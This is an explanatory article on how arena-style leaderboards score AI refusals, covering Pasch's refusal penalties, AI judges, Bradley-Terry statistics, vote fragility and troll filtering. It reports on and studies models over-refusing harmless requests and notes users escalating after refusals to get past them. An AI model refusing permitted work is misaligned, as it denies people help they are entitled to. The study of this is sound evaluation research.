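| Share of prompts refused | Overall win rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 3% | 48.9% | about 8 |
| 10% | 46.3% | about 26 |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the rival never refuses. They ignore ties, but counting each tie as half a win and using Pasch's estimates for both wins and losses gives similar results, about 7 and 24 points. If every model refused the same prompts, none would lose points, so the penalty applies to models that refuse more than their rivals. Pasch's battles took place before 2025, and the penalty may be smaller for newer models that refuse less bluntly.

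Even so, 8 points is a lot at the top of the table, where the first two models were about that far apart in autumn 2026. The 26-point loss is larger but easier to justify. Arena's filter flagged only about 3% of requests, so even if it missed many risky ones, a model that refused 10% would probably be refusing many harmless requests.

Many refusals are short, and Arena can adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers. When LMSYS (2024) introduced this adjustment, several models moved noticeably, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising and GPT-4o-mini falling. But the adjustment is unlikely to remove the refusal penalty, because Pasch's 37.5-point estimate already accounts for length.

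The calculation also takes the prompts as given, but people who expect a refusal may not ask. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to model two decisions together: whether to type a risky prompt, and which answer to choose given that a model might refuse. They used a discrete choice model, which estimates how much people value each option from the options they pick.

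They found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but refused more often than open-source ones. This let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky requests. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy would remove that advantage and could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. Market shares inferred from battles may not match what people would choose as a regular chatbot, but open-source developers with weaker models still seem to have an incentive to answer requests that their rivals refuse, because doing so can gain votes. The scores don't show whether those requests should have been answered.

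### What a lost vote means

A refusal can lose for at least three reasons. The model may have refused a harmless question, as with the parent asking about a fever. It may have been right to refuse but been curt or preachy about it. Or it may have refused correctly and politely, but the user still wanted the answer.

On Arena, only the user whose request the model refused votes on the refusal, even when an answer could have harmed someone else. For example, a user who asks how to read a partner's private messages has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal, but the partner, who has an equally good reason to vote for it, has no vote. When a user asks something like how many tablets would be lethal, the user may be the one at risk, but a vote cast during a crisis is poor evidence of what would be good for that person.

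There is a strong case for treating users' dislike of a refusal as evidence of over-refusal, because users know why they asked and the model has to infer it. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals followed prompts that the filter hadn't flagged, and these often involved light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. A developer who dismissed the votes on those prompts as irresponsible would miss a real fault. Voters also judged refusals of flagged prompts less harshly, so they weren't punishing all refusals equally.

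This argument works well for harmless requests but much less well for risky ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people playing a malicious user reacted more negatively to refusals than people playing an innocent one. Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether participants stayed in character, and pretending to have a bad motive is very different from having one. But if real users behave the same way, the most negative votes will often come from the people the model was most right to refuse, so developers can't use the strength of the dislike to identify which refusals were mistakes.

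Counting refusals doesn't show which ones were mistakes. In *RefusalBench*, a test of biology prompts by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). A model can therefore lose many votes through refusals without being any safer than its rivals.

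### Do people leave after a refusal?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, raises a different objection to Pasch's work, that it makes no causal adjustment. People who send risky prompts may behave differently from other users whatever answer they get. A chat model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so Kireyev compared conversations that began with nearly identical prompts to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message.

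The study covers 15 models in two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, with some models appearing in more than one set of conversations. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Unadjusted comparisons could be badly wrong. Users of the open model Koala-13B were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

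This problem affects Pasch's results less, because both answers in a battle respond to the same prompt from the same person. Refusals' 4% win rate against normal answers can't simply reflect impatient users, since each user had a normal answer to compare with the refusal. One model could still be better than the other, which is why Pasch's adjustment for the model matters.

Kireyev's measure is also ambiguous. If someone gives up on reading a partner's messages after a refusal and closes the page, the refusal has worked, but the log records a lost user. Users may also keep chatting because they are trying to get past a refusal. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev attributes the extra activity there to persistent users, so a site that took continued chatting as a sign of satisfaction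 would misclassify them.

### How automated judges treat the same refusals

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' judgements with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B on the same battles. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama.

Part of that gap arises because the AI judges seldom declared a tie, which raised the win rate of almost everything. A fairer comparison leaves out the ties and looks only at battles with a winner:

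| Share of decisive battles won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Users and the AI judges differed widely on ethical refusals but very little on technical ones. Users penalised ethical refusals more heavily than technical ones, while both AI judges penalised them less heavily. This pattern held after Pasch adjusted for length and for the opponent's answer. The adjusted penalty for an ethical refusal was 32 points from users, 12 from GPT-4o and 23 from Llama. For a technical refusal, it was 20, 20 and 29 points respectively.

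According to Pasch, companies train their models to value safety, so the models give higher ratings to answers that show it. The study didn't examine the judges' training, so it can't confirm this explanation. But the judges probably don't favor refusals in general, because they gave technical refusals little or no extra credit.

A judge's instructions can also build in a preference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes instructions that define refusal as the correct response to dangerous requests. They require the refusal to be brief and penalise long ones that restate risky content, although Arena's voters tended to favour longer refusals. Pasch used a standard prompt to pick the better answer, so such instructions can't explain Pasch's result.

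Automated judges also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score their five styles of answer. Partial compliance, which people liked best after full compliance, often scored lowest. When the user had a malicious motive, several of the models ranked direct refusal first. But on a set of requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive.

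Pasch doesn't say whether users or AI judges are right about refusals, and the data can't show which are. The AI judges didn't request the answer, which removes one source of bias, but that doesn't mean they represent the interests of third parties, such as a partner whose messages the user wants to read. They may just be applying their developers' rules. If GPT-4o prefers a refusal and the user prefers the answer, the disagreement is a good reason for a person to read the conversation, but not enough to overrule either judgement.

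### Telling the cases apart

When a refusal loses a vote, the site could learn much more from the result by collecting a few extra facts. The most useful would be a judgement of whether the request was dangerous, made by people who didn't write it and haven't seen the answers. If they considered it harmless, the loss would be good evidence of over-refusal, but if they considered it dangerous, the site could infer little from the loss about whether the model should have refused.

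Separating the effect of a refusal's tone from the effect of refusing requires an experiment. For a sample of prompts, the site could pair the same normal answer with either a curt refusal or a considerate one, chosen at random for each voter. If the considerate refusal won far more often, wording would be part of why refusals lose. To separate the effect of refusing from a model's general quality, the site could borrow Kireyev's idea and run one model on the same prompt until it had produced both a refusal and an answer, then show voters the two side by side. The site would need to screen the answers first, because some of the requests would be dangerous.

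| Why the refusal lost | Independent view of the request | Effect of a kinder wording | What uninvolved readers would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Harmless | Probably small | An answer |
| Curt tone | Harmful | Large | A better-worded refusal |
| Correct refusal that the user disliked | Harmful | Probably small | The refusal |

Real cases will overlap, since a model can refuse a harmless question rudely. To help separate them, the site could ask voters after they choose a winner, "Should the model have answered this?" A user who voted against a refusal but said "no" would be objecting to how the model refused. A user who said "yes" might have found an over-refusal or might just want the answer, so the site would still need the independent view of the request.

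When a request involves somebody else, the independent readers should include people in that person's position. For the request about reading a partner's private messages, the site could ask people whose partners have spied on them, and report their views separately from the votes of people who wanted to know how to do it.

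## Turning votes into scores

Arena calculates its main scores from votes alone, although independent readers can also judge whether a model was right to refuse. It uses a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The method works well for finding which model people prefer, even when two models have never been compared directly. Whether it can identify the safer model depends mostly on how many votes concern risky prompts and what voters considered when choosing.

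### From wins to points

Suppose each model has a strength, *π*, which is a positive number. Model A's chance of beating model B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = *π*<sub>A</sub> / (*π*<sub>A</sub> + *π*<sub>B</sub>).

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, A wins 60% of the time. The odds of an A win are 3 to 2, the ratio of the strengths. Sums are easier to work with than ratios, so statisticians write each strength as *π* = *e*<sup>*ξ*</sup> and call *ξ* the model's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*<sup>*ξ*<sub>A</sub></sup> gives

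P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*ξ*<sub>A</sub> − *ξ*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

To find the scores, Arena looks for the values that would have made the actual votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If A won 60 of 100 battles and *p* is its chance of winning each one, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*<sup>60</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>. The logarithm of this has its peak where

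60/*p* − 40/(1 − *p*) = 0,

so *p* = 0.6. The odds are 1.5, and the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

With hundreds of models, a computer adjusts all the scores together until each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case and multiply to 2.25, so the scores predict that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C side by side.

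Arena then converts the scores to a scale from chess, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one:

gap in points = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(odds) ≈ 174 × (*ξ*<sub>A</sub> − *ξ*<sub>B</sub>).

| Gap in points | Odds | Higher model's predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The top row shows the gap between the top two models on the text leaderboard in November 2026, both from Google. A voter would prefer the higher-scoring model about 51 times in 100.

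This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model wouldn't change the formula's predictions. The scale therefore needs a fixed point, and Arena set one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A score of 1,500 doesn't correspond to any particular share of good or safe answers. If every model started giving twice as many dangerous answers but voters still preferred the same models by the same margins, no score would change.

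Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. This suits people because their skill changes over time. A model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter, and Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) gives the technical reason, which is that when true scores exist, fitting all the votes at once converges on them, while updating after each game doesn't.

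### Votes that name no winner

Bradley and Terry's formula does not account for ties, so Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes. Chen and colleagues treated "both are bad" votes the same way when they calculated scores from Arena's public log. In that log, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad."

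Suppose A wins 24 of 100 battles, B wins 16, and voters reject both answers in the other 60. Each rejection counts as half a win for both models, so A scores 54%, which puts it about 28 points ahead on the Elo scale. A's lead would be the same if those 60 voters had declared a tie because both answers were excellent. Rejecting both answers is the strongest safety complaint a voter can make, but it has the same effect on the score as praising both.

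Leaving out the 60 votes would give A 24 wins out of 40, a lead of 70 points. Neither figure is obviously the right one, because it depends on what a tie means. Some extensions of the Bradley-Terry model make ties a separate outcome. In one, by Rao and Kupper, the voter declares a tie when the two answers seem too close to call. The model has an extra number, *ν*, for how readily this happens:

P(A beats B) = *π*<sub>A</sub> / (*π*<sub>A</sub> + *νπ*<sub>B</sub>).

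If *ν* = 2 and two models are equally strong, each wins a third of their battles and the remaining third are ties. Ties become rarer as the difference in the models' strengths grows.

On Arena, a draw is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined 106,000 text battles and found that draws were about as common between models with very different scores as between models with close ones. Draws were slightly rarer only in the most unequal tenth of pairings. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 had rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. That makes sense, because any decent model can answer a simple factual question such as what the capital of France is.

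Tang and colleagues also replayed the battles in order and predicted each result from the scores so far. When they stopped updating the scores after draws, the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry predictions rose by a relative 1% or so, on average, across three sets of battles. Removing the same number of votes at random produced no gain. Draws made up 30–40% of battles, so they presumably include "both are bad" votes as well as ordinary ties.

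Ignoring draws is therefore reasonable when the goal is to predict which model will win the next battle. It would be a mistake when measuring safety, because it discards the battles in which both models gave a dangerous answer. A site could leave votes that reject both answers out of the scores but publish how often each model received such votes on risky prompts.

### Why some pairs can meet more often

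Arena chooses which models to pair using a sampling rule, designed by Chiang and colleagues, that favours the pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulation, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates as precisely as evenly random pairing did with 6,800. The saving was much smaller for the scores themselves, where the rule needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200.

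Uneven pairing would distort a ranking by raw win rate. If one of two equally strong models meets only opponents 100 points above it and the other meets only opponents 100 points below, the first wins 36% of its battles and the second 64%. The Bradley-Terry fit gives them the same score because it compares each result with what the opponent's score would predict, so a loss to a strong model lowers a model's score less than a loss to a weak one.

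The formula works as long as the choice of which models to pair doesn't depend on the prompt or the voter. If a site sent its risky prompts mainly to models with a reputation for caution, those models would get harder prompts than the others, and the formula couldn't correct for the difference.

This method also relies on the formula being right. When no set of scores fits every pair, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs have the most votes. Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair, to estimate the scores that even pairing would have produced. Arena improved the weighting in July 2025, mainly to be fair to new and retired models with few battles. This increased the uncertainty, as reweighting by group also does. These weights correct for which opponents the models faced, whereas group weights correct for who voted.

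### One order for everything

The formula assumes that models can be ranked in a single order of quality. If A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100, each model has won 100 of its 200 battles, so all three get the same score. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although one model in each pair actually won 60% of the time.

Perfect circles like this are probably rare. A more common problem is that the gap between two models depends on the subject. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to 30 prompts on each of several subjects. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those are leads of about 585 and 23 points. If each model has a single score, the lead falls somewhere in between, depending on how many people ask about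 each subject.

Risky prompts have very little say in that average. Suppose voters prefer a reckless model to a cautious one in 55% of everyday battles, but in only 20% of battles on risky prompts. With risky prompts making up 3% of the total, the reckless model wins

0.97 × 55% + 0.03 × 20% ≈ 54%

of all battles and leads by about 27 points. Without any risky prompts it would lead by 35. Losing four out of five battles where safety was at stake has cost it only seven or eight points.

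Arena publishes scores for parts of its data. In November 2025 it added leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare, which would presumably cover a question about a child's fever. But voters on those prompts still choose the answer they prefer overall, rather than judging which is safer.

### How many votes are enough

Return to the pair in which A wins 60% of the battles, a lead of 70 points. If this comes from 1,000 votes, the standard error of the share is

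√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 57% to 63%, which corresponds to a lead of about 49 to 92 points. A is clearly ahead, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

About 30 of the 1,000 votes would concern flagged prompts. Suppose the site asked those voters which answer was safer, and 18 of them, again 60%, chose A. The interval now runs from about 42% to 78%. A's safety score could be more than 200 points above B's or about 50 points below it, so the site can't tell which model is safer.

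The site would need about 93 votes on risky prompts to narrow the interval to ten percentage points either side. Since only 3% of votes are on risky prompts, it would have to collect about 3,100 votes on this one pair of models. The interval would still start at 50%, which is barely enough to put A ahead. If A's true share were 55%, the site would need about 380 votes on risky prompts, or nearly 13,000 in all, to tell the models apart.

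No large site has that many votes for every pair. Arena's 427 text models make 90,951 possible pairs, which leaves an average of about 100 votes per pair, about three of them on flagged prompts. But the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't need votes for every pair, because it also uses A's and B's battles with other models. Each model has an average of 43,000 votes, so a 3% share would give it roughly 1,300 on flagged prompts. That is enough to estimate a typical model's score to within about 19 points, if we treat its opponents' scores as known. A site of Arena's size could therefore build a safety leaderboard from ordinary traffic if it also asked voters on risky prompts about harm.

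In a set of one million conversations from 2023, a filter flagged fewer than one in 1,000 for self-harm. At that rate, a model would have about 40 votes on self-harm, and its score on the subject would be uncertain by more than 100 points in either direction.

### Ranks and near-ties

Arena puts a 95% interval around every score. It used to calculate these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new sets of votes from the real ones and recalculating the scores for each set. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

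In November 2025, Arena also began to show a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. With four invented models:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,490 to 1,510 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
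| B | 1,492 | 1,484 to 1,500 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| C | 1,470 | 1,464 to 1,476 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| D | 1,465 | 1,456 to 1,474 | 4 | 3 to 4 |

The method in the 2024 paper gave each model only its best possible rank, so A and B would both have been first. The new version shows more clearly how low each model might rank.

Treating two models as tied whenever their intervals overlap errs on the side of declaring ties. Suppose two models are 15 points apart and each score has an interval of 10 points either way. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the interval for the difference is only about 14 points either way. The lead is therefore probably real. For someone choosing between two particular models, the interval for the difference is more useful than the separate intervals.

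All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from which votes happened to come in. They don't account for voters' errors, such as failing to notice a wrong dose in an answer. If voters keep missing such errors, collecting more votes makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it.

### Adjusting for style

Voters like long, well-formatted answers, so a model can gain points by writing them. If two models give equally good advice but voters pick the wordier one 55% of the time, the ordinary fit would put it 35 points ahead.

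Style control adds these features to the regression. The logarithm of the odds that A wins becomes

(*ξ*<sub>A</sub> − *ξ*<sub>B</sub>) + *β*<sub>1</sub> × (difference in length) + *β*<sub>2</sub> × (difference in formatting).

The computer estimates the *β*s together with the scores, which is possible because the same model writes long answers in some battles and short ones in others. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, *β*<sub>1</sub> accounts for that advantage, and the scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMArena published the code in December 2025 in a free package called Arena-Rank.

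GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings when Arena introduced style control in 2024, which suggests that its earlier position was partly due to presentation. But the same adjustment doesn't necessarily suit every setting. In August 2025, Arena went back to scoring its web search leaderboard without style control because style affected those votes differently.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. When it began counting battles inserted into single-model chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also supplied the earlier answers in the chat. It added a term for each bias. Correcting for screen position removes no useful information, because a model's score shouldn't depend on which side its answer appeared on.

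Arena could also adjust for caution by adding a term for battles in which one model refuses and the other answers. The model that lost 26 points by refusing 10% of prompts would then get most of them back, whether it had refused to give a lethal dose or a child's dose. Caution differs from other features because adjusting for it would remove a deserved penalty for over-refusal along with an undeserved one for sensible refusals.

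Adjusting scores for caution would estimate how models compare when they are equally cautious, so it would not reward a model for being careful. For safety, we often want to know how much their caution differs. An editor can shorten an answer or remove its bold type without changing the advice, but those edits can't turn a refusal into an answer.

The length adjustment already indirectly affects how much credit a model gets for caution. A warning to check the strength of the syrup makes an answer longer. If voters prefer the answer because of the warning, the regression may attribute part of that preference to length, and the model gets less credit for a useful warning.

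A more careful version would have separate terms for refusing harmless requests and refusing dangerous ones, based on independent judgements of the requests. The site could then remove only the penalty for refusing dangerous requests. This seems fairer, but the score would no longer summarise what voters preferred, because it would include the site's own view that their preferences shouldn't count on some questions, and the site would have to disclose that.

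### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change which model ranked first.

Testing the removal of every possible pair of votes would have required recalculating the leaderboard about 1.65 billion times. A faster method uses a formula to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. It removes the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, then recalculates the scores exactly to check whether the order changed. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The method can miss fragile rankings, but the exact recalculation confirms any it reports.

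The two models that swapped places were both preview versions of GPT-4. The runner-up had lost one battle to Vicuna-13B, ranked around 43rd, over how to package Python code, and another to a model ranked 45th, over project ideas for a student's CV. GPT-5.1 later compared both pairs of answers and judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, suggested the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

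Upsets like these affect scores most because more surprising votes have more influence. When a model expected to win 95% of the time loses, its score falls almost twice as much as it would after a loss to an equal opponent. Even so, removing one such defeat adds only about a fifth of a point to the score of a model that has 5,000 votes and wins about three-quarters of its battles. Removing two could reverse the order of two models only if they had been less than half a point apart, a gap at which voters would prefer the leader barely more than 50% of the time.

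Dropping two votes changed which model ranked first, but the two models were already practically tied, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% removed, it stayed first 97% of the time. When they used ranks based on intervals, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place.

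Close scores only partly explain why removing a few votes can change the top-ranked model. After the researchers removed every battle involving the second-placed model, they still needed to drop only 38 votes to change the leader. With the second- to fifth-placed models removed, they needed to drop 63, about 0.1% of the original votes.

By contrast, on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, the leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) were removed.

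| Votes | Judges | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | Mostly graduate students | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of MT-bench's ranking to its expert judges and demanding questions. The judges can't be the main reason, since the ranking was also fairly stable with an AI judge. The questions may well have helped, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which leaves less chance of a near-tie at the top. Basketball supports this reading, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team even though game results don't depend on how carefully judges rate answers.

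A safety ranking would be more sensitive to individual votes. With 1,300 risky votes per model instead of 43,000, each vote has about 33 times as much influence, and a few misclicks could move a model by several points. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, which would let a site give less weight to guesses. Before announcing that one model is the safest, a site could also run their check and report how many votes the claim is based on.

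### One score or two

A single preference vote combines judgements of helpfulness and harm. Their relative weight depends on how many risky prompts the site receives and how much each voter cares about harm, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice. A site that asks about the two separately can publish both results or combine them using weights it chooses.

In this invented example, the first column is the share of everyday prompts that a model answers well, and the second is the share of risky prompts that it handles safely.

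| Model | Helpful | Safe | Equal weights | 70% helpful, 30% safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 80 | 84 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| R | 70 | 90 | 80 | 76 |

With equal weights, the three models are tied, although P gives an unsafe answer to 30% of risky prompts and R to 10%. P ranks first if helpfulness gets more weight, and R ranks first if safety does. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and voting cannot determine which weights are correct.

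The sum also determines how many good answers offset an unsafe one. At equal weights, P's 20 extra good answers per 100 everyday prompts offset its 20 extra unsafe answers per 100 risky prompts. That may be acceptable if the unsafe answers are mildly rude, but no number of good everyday answers should offset instructions for poisoning somebody.

Combining the scores also hides uncertainty. The helpfulness score might come from thousands of votes and the safety score from a few dozen. If helpfulness is accurate to within one point and safety to within ten, their average is accurate only to within about five, and nearly all of that error comes from the safety score. Readers who see only the average and its interval can't tell that the model's helpfulness was measured much more precisely than its safety.

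A single score is still useful because a buyer has to pick one model, and a table with ten columns lets companies advertise whichever column they lead. Separate scores can also mislead when people read them alone, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect mark for safety. But a site can publish separate scores for helpfulness and safety and let visitors set the weights, so that a school and a novelist get different rankings from the same data. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Wu and Aji to give each model several ratings, because a single rating gave too much credit to fluent writing and too little to facts. Arena's factuality adjustment is a step in this direction.

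Another option is to exclude any model that gives harmful answers to more than, say, 1% of risky prompts, and rank the rest by helpfulness. A model then can't make up for exceeding the limit by being more helpful. This method needs absolute ratings, because Bradley-Terry scores show only which model is safer than another. It also needs many ratings, because a model with no harmful answers in 30 could still have a true rate of nearly 10%. It takes about 300 answers, none of them harmful, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

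The harm score can mislead because it adds up harms of differing severity. If one model insults users in 4% of risky conversations and another gives a fatal drug dose in 1%, a simple count makes the second look four times safer. A site should report the gravest harms separately, even if there are few cases and the confidence intervals are wide.

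## Finding careless, hostile and coordinated raters

A few bad votes can change a safety score based on only a few dozen. Suppose five visitors vote on the same two answers about a child's fever. The first clicks at random to get past the question. The second thinks the answers are equally good and picks the one on the left. The third knows that one answer gives a dangerous dose and votes for it as a joke. The fourth belongs to a group that has agreed to back one company's model, and the fifth pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict. If all five choose the same answer, the site records five identical votes, although only the second visitor gave an honest opinion.

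### Random votes and one-sided votes

Suppose people who read both answers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points on Arena's scale. If 10% of all votes are random, A's share becomes

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%.

If that 10% all go to B instead, A's share is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 0% = 54%.

The random votes cut A's lead to 63 points and the one-sided votes cut it to 28. No number of random votes would be expected to put B ahead, but one-sided votes put B ahead once they exceed a sixth of the total.

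Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how random and biased votes affect rankings, using about 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st. When the 10% favoured the model being tested, all three models rose, by four to nine places.

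Each of the three models had few votes, because together they appeared in under 10% of the battles. A change that takes only one point off a 60% share could therefore move one of them five places. Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes before rising five with 10%, which suggests that much of the movement was chance. The 10% rate of random votes is an assumption, because Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many voters are careless.

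Random clicking distorts the results of a question about harm far more. Suppose 1% of one model's answers and 3% of another's could hurt somebody, and the site asks voters whether each answer is harmful, "yes" or "no." If 10% of the votes are random and half of those are "yes," the site reports 5.9% and 7.7%. The second model is three times as dangerous as the first but looks only 1.3 times as dangerous, and most of the reported harm is false.

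### Honest votes that look careless

Disagreement with other raters may not be a reliable sign of carelessness on open-ended questions, because careful raters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues tested this with questions such as how to improve the education system. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students rated pairs of answers on qualities such as reasoning and organisation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

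A filter based on agreement would therefore have trouble telling these students from people clicking at random. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since raters who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This requires many votes from each person, but most visitors to a public site cast only a few.

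### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is the best-documented case of a public demo with hostile users, though chat models have changed a great deal since 2022, when it was released. When a visitor gave a message a thumbs down, the site offered five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

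Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers check an early sample of these reactions. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the team counted a message as disliked if any one of its three checkers disliked it, which made dislikes easier to confirm than likes.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* covers a larger sample of 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022. Meta's researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met that test. This figure measures abusive or provocative conversations rather than dishonest ratings, since somebody can insult a chatbot and still rate its replies sincerely.

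Visitors flagged 2,272 of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, but crowdworkers judged 45.8% of those messages to be good. The share was 44% in ordinary conversations and 50% in adversarial ones. Among the messages that users in adversarial conversations left unrated, 77% were good, so if these users had flagged at random, the share among flagged messages should have been close to that. Many of these users were therefore probably flagging messages they really objected to, and the researchers also concluded that much of this feedback was genuine.

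Nobody knows how many BlenderBot 3 users gave ratings in bad faith. A visitor who flagged a message that crowdworkers thought was fine may have been a troll, tapped the wrong button, or seen something the crowdworkers missed.

### Scoring the person as well as the message

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated trolls so that they could test filters against a known number of them. They divided messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe among imaginary users, and corrupted the labels of half the users. Then they trained a classifier on the resulting data and measured its error rate on clean data, where guessing would give 50%.

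The most effective filter trains a classifier on most of the labels, uses it to predict the rest, and repeats this until every message has a prediction. It then removes all the labels of any user who disagrees with the predictions too often, and only the disagreeing labels of other users. The final classifier learns from the labels that are left.

| What half the users did | Error with no filter | Filtering by message only | Filtering by user and message | Removing every bad label |
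|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong (all honest) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Labelled mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Sent only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at the person helps because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. Another of the team's filters makes this explicit by giving each label the score

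*α* × (trust in this label) + (1 − *α*) × (average trust in the user's other labels),

where trust is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. Suppose two users each give a label with a trust of 0.4, and *α* is 0.5. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65. If the second user's average 0.2, it is 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the first user's odd label and removes the second's.

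None of the filters helped with users who sent only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them safe, because the training data then had no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the classifier to learn from. This is a serious gap for a safety site, where harms can also be subtle, such as a wrong dose in a fluent answer.

The filters also removed good labels. In the test with reversed labels, nearly half of what the most effective filter removed wasn't troll data. The experiments were small, with about 200 messages from roughly 20 imaginary users in each training set.

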